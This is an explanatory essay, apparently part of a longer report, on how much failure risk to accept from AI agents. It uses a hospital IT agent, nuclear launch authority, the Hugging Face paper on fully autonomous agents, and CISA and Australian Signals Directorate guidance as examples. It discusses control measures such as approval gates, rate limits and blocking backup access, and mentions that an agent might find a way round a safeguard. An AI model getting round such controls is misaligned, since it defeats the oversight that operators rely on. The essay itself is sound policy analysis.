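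Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this applies to every option. Banning agents must also have some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, perhaps because a country then fails to stop an attack. If both options have infinite expected harm, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

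Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That is sensible, but it concedes that a probability can be low enough to ignore. (The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to study a planet on which life had ended.)

Treating human extinction as a finite loss rather than an infinite one leads to a similar limit in practice. If British regulators extended their limit for industrial sites (50 deaths once in 5,000 years) in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed all 8 billion people would be tolerable once in 800 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. Counting future generations would make the limit even stricter. Nobody could distinguish a rate that low from zero, so it makes little difference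 whether a regulator treats the loss as finite or infinite.

The failure rate makes a large difference for smaller disasters, to which the ruin argument doesn't apply. Taleb and colleagues reserve that argument for harm that can spread through a whole system and destroy it. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because even a bad accident would stay local. By the same standard, an outage that killed 50 people at one hospital network would be a catastrophe but not ruin. Their argument would come closer to applying if one agent ran most of a country's hospitals, power stations and telephone networks, because a single flaw could then also disable what people needed to repair the damage. Part of their worry about modified crops is similarly that farmers plant the same crop over huge areas.

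The statistician Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, thinks this distinction is the useful part of the argument. Car crashes kill people more or less independently, whereas a global war or an asteroid would kill them all at once, and he agrees that society should treat these dangers differently.

Even with this restriction, the rule would forbid many things that people accept. Taleb and colleagues point out that modern transport spreads diseases between once-isolated parts of the world. A pandemic can reach everyone, so a strict reading of the rule would ban air travel. They exempt antibiotics as long as use "remains limited to the local", but doctors prescribe antibiotics worldwide, and the paper's own table of medical side effects lists resistant bacteria. To the objection that the rule would cause paralysis, they reply that someone who crosses a road carelessly doesn't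 cause everyone else to die, which is true but doesn't address air travel. Anyone who wants to keep air travel has to argue either that its benefits outweigh the risk or that the risk is low enough, and both arguments accept some risk.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the claim that the acceptable failure rate is zero. They recommend building barriers that stop harm from spreading and changing plans so that ruin is no longer a possible outcome. For agents, that could mean buying from several suppliers, updating one site at a time, and never letting one agent control both a system and its backups.

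### Can anyone show that the rate is low enough?

Someone can consider one catastrophe in 10,000 years tolerable and still refuse to use an agent because nobody can show that it meets that limit. Without other safeguards, testing it would take about 30,000 years. In May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and other security agencies reported that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly capture real conditions. They said the resulting gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

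Getting from there to a refusal requires a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Taleb and colleagues put it on whoever proposes the risky action. Gelman is sceptical of such rules because they resemble judging a bet by its possible losses and ignoring its possible gains. The hospital also never had to prove that its human administrators met the limit.

But the hospital can reach much the same conclusion without a rule about proof. Suppose it believes that its agent is either very safe, with one catastrophe in 100,000 years, or dangerous, with one in ten years. If it thinks these are equally likely, the expected rate is about one catastrophe in 20 years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the agent is dangerous. To bring the expected rate down to one in 10,000 years, the hospital would have to be 99.91% sure that the agent is safe. Uncertainty about the agent's safety is therefore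 a reason for caution even for someone who only weighs expected harm against benefits.

An enforced limit, such as blocking the agent's access to the backups, is usually the best safeguard because it holds however often the agent fails. The limit might have gaps, but engineers can search for gaps much more easily than for a rare flaw in a language model.

This answer works when the operator can take away the catastrophic action and still have a useful agent. Suppose an agent controls the flow of oxygen to a hospital's wards. A mechanical valve that never lets the flow drop below a safe minimum removes the worst outcome, and the agent can still save oxygen. But if an electricity company's agent decides when to cut off one district to prevent a blackout everywhere else, the company can't take away the dangerous action, because cutting people off is the agent's job. The company can limit the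 agent to one district at a time, but the agent could still choose the district with the hospital in it unless somebody adds a rule against that. After enough such rules, there may be little left for the agent to decide.

For decisions of this kind, the argument from ignorance is hard to answer at present. It applies to language models, not to automation in general. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down without human approval when instruments detect certain dangerous conditions, and regulators accept this because the equipment is simple enough for engineers to analyse. The argument is also temporary, since it would no longer hold if very rare failures could be measured reliably.

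### Must a person make some decisions?

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment was conditional on how reliable AI is.

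The limit on the chance that an American warhead will detonate by accident in normal conditions is one in a billion. The people responsible for these weapons accept that small risk, but they refuse to let a machine decide to launch them, however small the risk of catastrophe. Their refusal therefore can't rest on the idea that any risk of a nuclear explosion is unacceptable.

If it were proven that an agent would make fewer mistakes than any president about launching nuclear weapons, some people would hand over the decision, which means that their objection was about reliability. Others would still refuse, and might say that only someone with the authority to start a war may make that decision, or that somebody must be answerable for it.

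Almost everyone takes this view of some less dramatic decisions. Suppose a program could predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a patient would agree to an operation. The surgeon would still have to ask, because the patient has a right to decide, and an accurate prediction doesn't satisfy that right. So it is coherent to hold that a person must decide whatever the error rate.

Most of the hospital agent's work is different, because nobody has a right to have a human install security patches. But if an attack forces the hospital to shut down some systems to save others, somebody has to choose which patients face the greater danger. The hospital could reasonably reserve that choice for its staff, even if an agent would choose slightly better on average.

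Accountability is a weaker reason than it first appears. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a mistaken payment that several agents approved together. Each agent handled a small part of the work and the logs were incomplete, so nobody could tell which part had gone wrong or who was responsible. That is a real problem, but a hospital can assign responsibility in advance by naming a director who answers for whatever the agent does. The agencies' advice is close to this, since they tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies. The director doesn't have to approve each action to be answerable, just as a factory owner is answerable for automatic machinery. Accountability is also a weak reason where the risk is nuclear war, because holding someone responsible afterwards would be worth very little.

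The other common reason is human control, which depends on whether the person can still say no. If the hospital lets its agent reset passwords, it can later withdraw that power and repair most of the damage, but nobody can withdraw a launch order once the missile has landed. This is a better reason for humans to make the launch decision, though their control also depends on what they know. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only what a computer has selected may have little real control. The 2022 commitment deals with this by covering the information behind the decision, whereas the American and Chinese leaders mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. Neither statement is a treaty, and a country would find it very difficult to check whether another was keeping its word.

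### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, extends the argument for human control to agents in general. It sorts systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing the program does next | Summarising a support ticket |
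| Router | Which path the program takes | Sending the ticket to the right team |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Choosing a patch and a server |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Working through a week of patches |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writing its own repair scripts |

They object only to the last level, at which an agent writes and runs new code. They argue that developers at the first four levels control the code an agent can use and can block dangerous routes, such as communication with outsiders. An agent at the last level can create security breaches its developers never foresaw. They also warn that actions which seem safe separately can combine to do harm, and that an agent might find a way round a safeguard. They think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit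 and risk.

Mitchell and colleagues based this conclusion on descriptions of agents from companies, surveys, case studies and news reports, and on their assessment of how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is also stronger than their analysis supports, because they found that greater autonomy brings benefits as well as risks for five of the 14 values, including efficiency and assistance to users.

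A bigger difficulty is deciding which agents the paper's objection covers. Its table counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous. Many programmers now use such agents every day, and some of those agents work in isolated test environments where a bad script can do little harm. The main text defines fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent that runs its own scripts on an isolated copy of the hospital's network isn't fully autonomous.

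The narrower definition makes the position much easier to defend. The position is then that people should always be able to enforce some limit on what an agent does, and the group recommends research into ways to verify that agents can't override such limits. The definition doesn't specify how tight the limits have to be, which the hospital has to decide.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that a fully autonomous artificial general intelligence might help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. That reply doesn't depend on the system's failure rate, so it fits the view that a person must decide. Most of the paper, by contrast, is about risks that could turn out to be larger or smaller than expected.

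Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised that there was no attack. This is good evidence for checking one source against another before doing anything irreversible, but less clear evidence for human judgement, because software could also have compared the systems. Historians also know only about alarms that somebody caught in time, since one that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

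An automatic launch would be dangerous even with good equipment. Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, and the warning system always detects it but also gives a false alarm once in ten years. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so a machine that launched at every alarm would start a war by mistake about 100 times as often as it responded to a real attack. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, false alarms would have to be rarer than one in 1,000 years. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm. In this case, a person who cares only about error rates should reject automatic launch, as should a person who cares about human authority.

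### What refusing agents costs

A hospital that refuses to use AI agents also takes a risk, because its staff may be slower to close security holes. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle can't settle such a choice because it "leads in no direction at all". If a regulator must forbid anything that might cause serious harm, it must also forbid doing nothing, since that might cause serious harm too.

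Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin, and that a small risk of ruin takes priority over a larger risk of ordinary harm. That is a fair answer if only one option could lead to ruin, but both using AI agents and doing without them might. If every hospital used the same agent, it could disable all of them at once. Without agents, malicious software could do the same by spreading faster than people can patch their systems.

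For the hospital, suppose suppliers disclose ten serious flaws a year, and each day a flaw remains open carries a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that takes clinical systems down for days. Staff need 14 days to patch the whole network, while an agent could do it in one. Suppose also that the agent causes an outage once in 1,000 years, which is ten times the rate the hospital allows.

| Expected outages in 1,000 years | Staff patch in 14 days | Agent patches in one day |
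|---|---|---|
| Attackers as they are now | 14 | 2 |
| Attackers three times as dangerous | 42 | 4 |

All these numbers are invented, but they show how an agent that fails to meet the limit could still prevent far more outages than it causes. The second row represents attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws more quickly. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this is possible, although criminals were not behind it. A slow defence allows more damage as attackers get faster.

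However, the calculation doesn't justify giving the agent broad powers. Nearly all the benefit comes from installing patches quickly, which doesn't require permission to delete backups or run arbitrary scripts. The agent should also be compared with the hospital's best alternative. Ordinary software can already install approved patches on thousands of computers. If that software could patch nine-tenths of the network on the first day, the agent would add much less than the table suggests.

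Safety limits have a drawback here too. At the monitor's limit of five hosts an hour, the agent would need 25 days to patch all 3,000 hosts, which is longer than the staff would take. To finish in a day, it would have to patch 125 an hour. The hospital could keep the limit of five for most changes and allow the higher rate only for patches that have already worked on a test group for several hours. If one of those patches still turned out to be harmful, it could damage many more machines before anyone noticed, so the hospital would have to decide whether that danger was greater than the danger of leaving hosts unpatched for longer.

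Operators can sometimes give people more time to decide, so the same argument about speed doesn't always justify handing over much larger decisions. People who use the argument this way say a human will always be too late if an enemy's computers can act within seconds. But a country with missiles on submarines can retaliate after a first strike, so its leaders don't have to decide before the enemy's missiles arrive. Likewise, a hospital can have a simple program disconnect an infected part of its network immediately and let staff decide more slowly what to do next. The program needs only a few fixed rules, and engineers can test it in advance.

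### Where official guidance draws the line

Two documents from government security agencies recommend limits on use rather than limits on failure rates. The earlier is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as a dam, a water treatment plant or traffic lights.

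The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, where "safety" means physical safety. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that language models can invent plausible but false information. Because this objection is about reliability, better evidence could in principle answer it. The agencies also write that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, but they add that people have always built tools to help with this and that AI tools are no different.

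The agencies write that organisations can't reduce risk to zero and should plan for incidents. They also accept some kinds of machine learning. According to the guidance, some industrial controllers already run small predictive models that detect faults or keep equipment in a known safe state. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the industrial network. They prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out and the AI has no permanent way into it, a limit that engineers can check.

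CISA and its partners give no maximum failure rate. They tell operators to set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI, but let them choose the numbers. Their worked example is a program that predicts when an industrial generator will need maintenance. The program should detect likely failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and lower maintenance costs by 15%, but the example gives no number for false alarms, requiring only that they be "rare".

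The hospital agent mostly manages office computers and servers, so the December guidance only partly applies to it. The guidance would apply directly if the agent could also change ventilation or oxygen controls. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before staff notice them.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies is specifically about agents, and advises using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out the hospital agent as described, since changing firewall rules and staff accounts is risky and sensitive. Resetting an ordinary user's password might qualify, but only if the agent couldn't reset an administrator's password.

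The same guidance explains how to control agents that do more dangerous work. It recommends human approval before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. For high-stakes actions, it suggests requiring several agents and a person to agree. These controls would be unnecessary if every organisation followed the advice about low-risk tasks, but the agencies presumably expect that many won't.

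Like the December guidance, it gives no failure rate. Part of its caution is provisional. "Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", the agencies write, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access in stages as evaluations allow. The advice never to grant broad or unrestricted access has no such time limit, which makes sense because least privilege is good practice even for trusted software.

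The agencies don't explain what would count as mature. A supplier could cite a new standard or a year without incidents as evidence of maturity. A cautious hospital could keep waiting for a way to measure very rare failures, which may never be developed. A more useful condition would specify the evidence required for each power given to an agent. For example, before letting an agent change firewall rules without approval, a hospital could require a tested way to restore the old rules, proof that the agent can't disable that restoration method, and a year of drills in which clinicians regained access within minutes.
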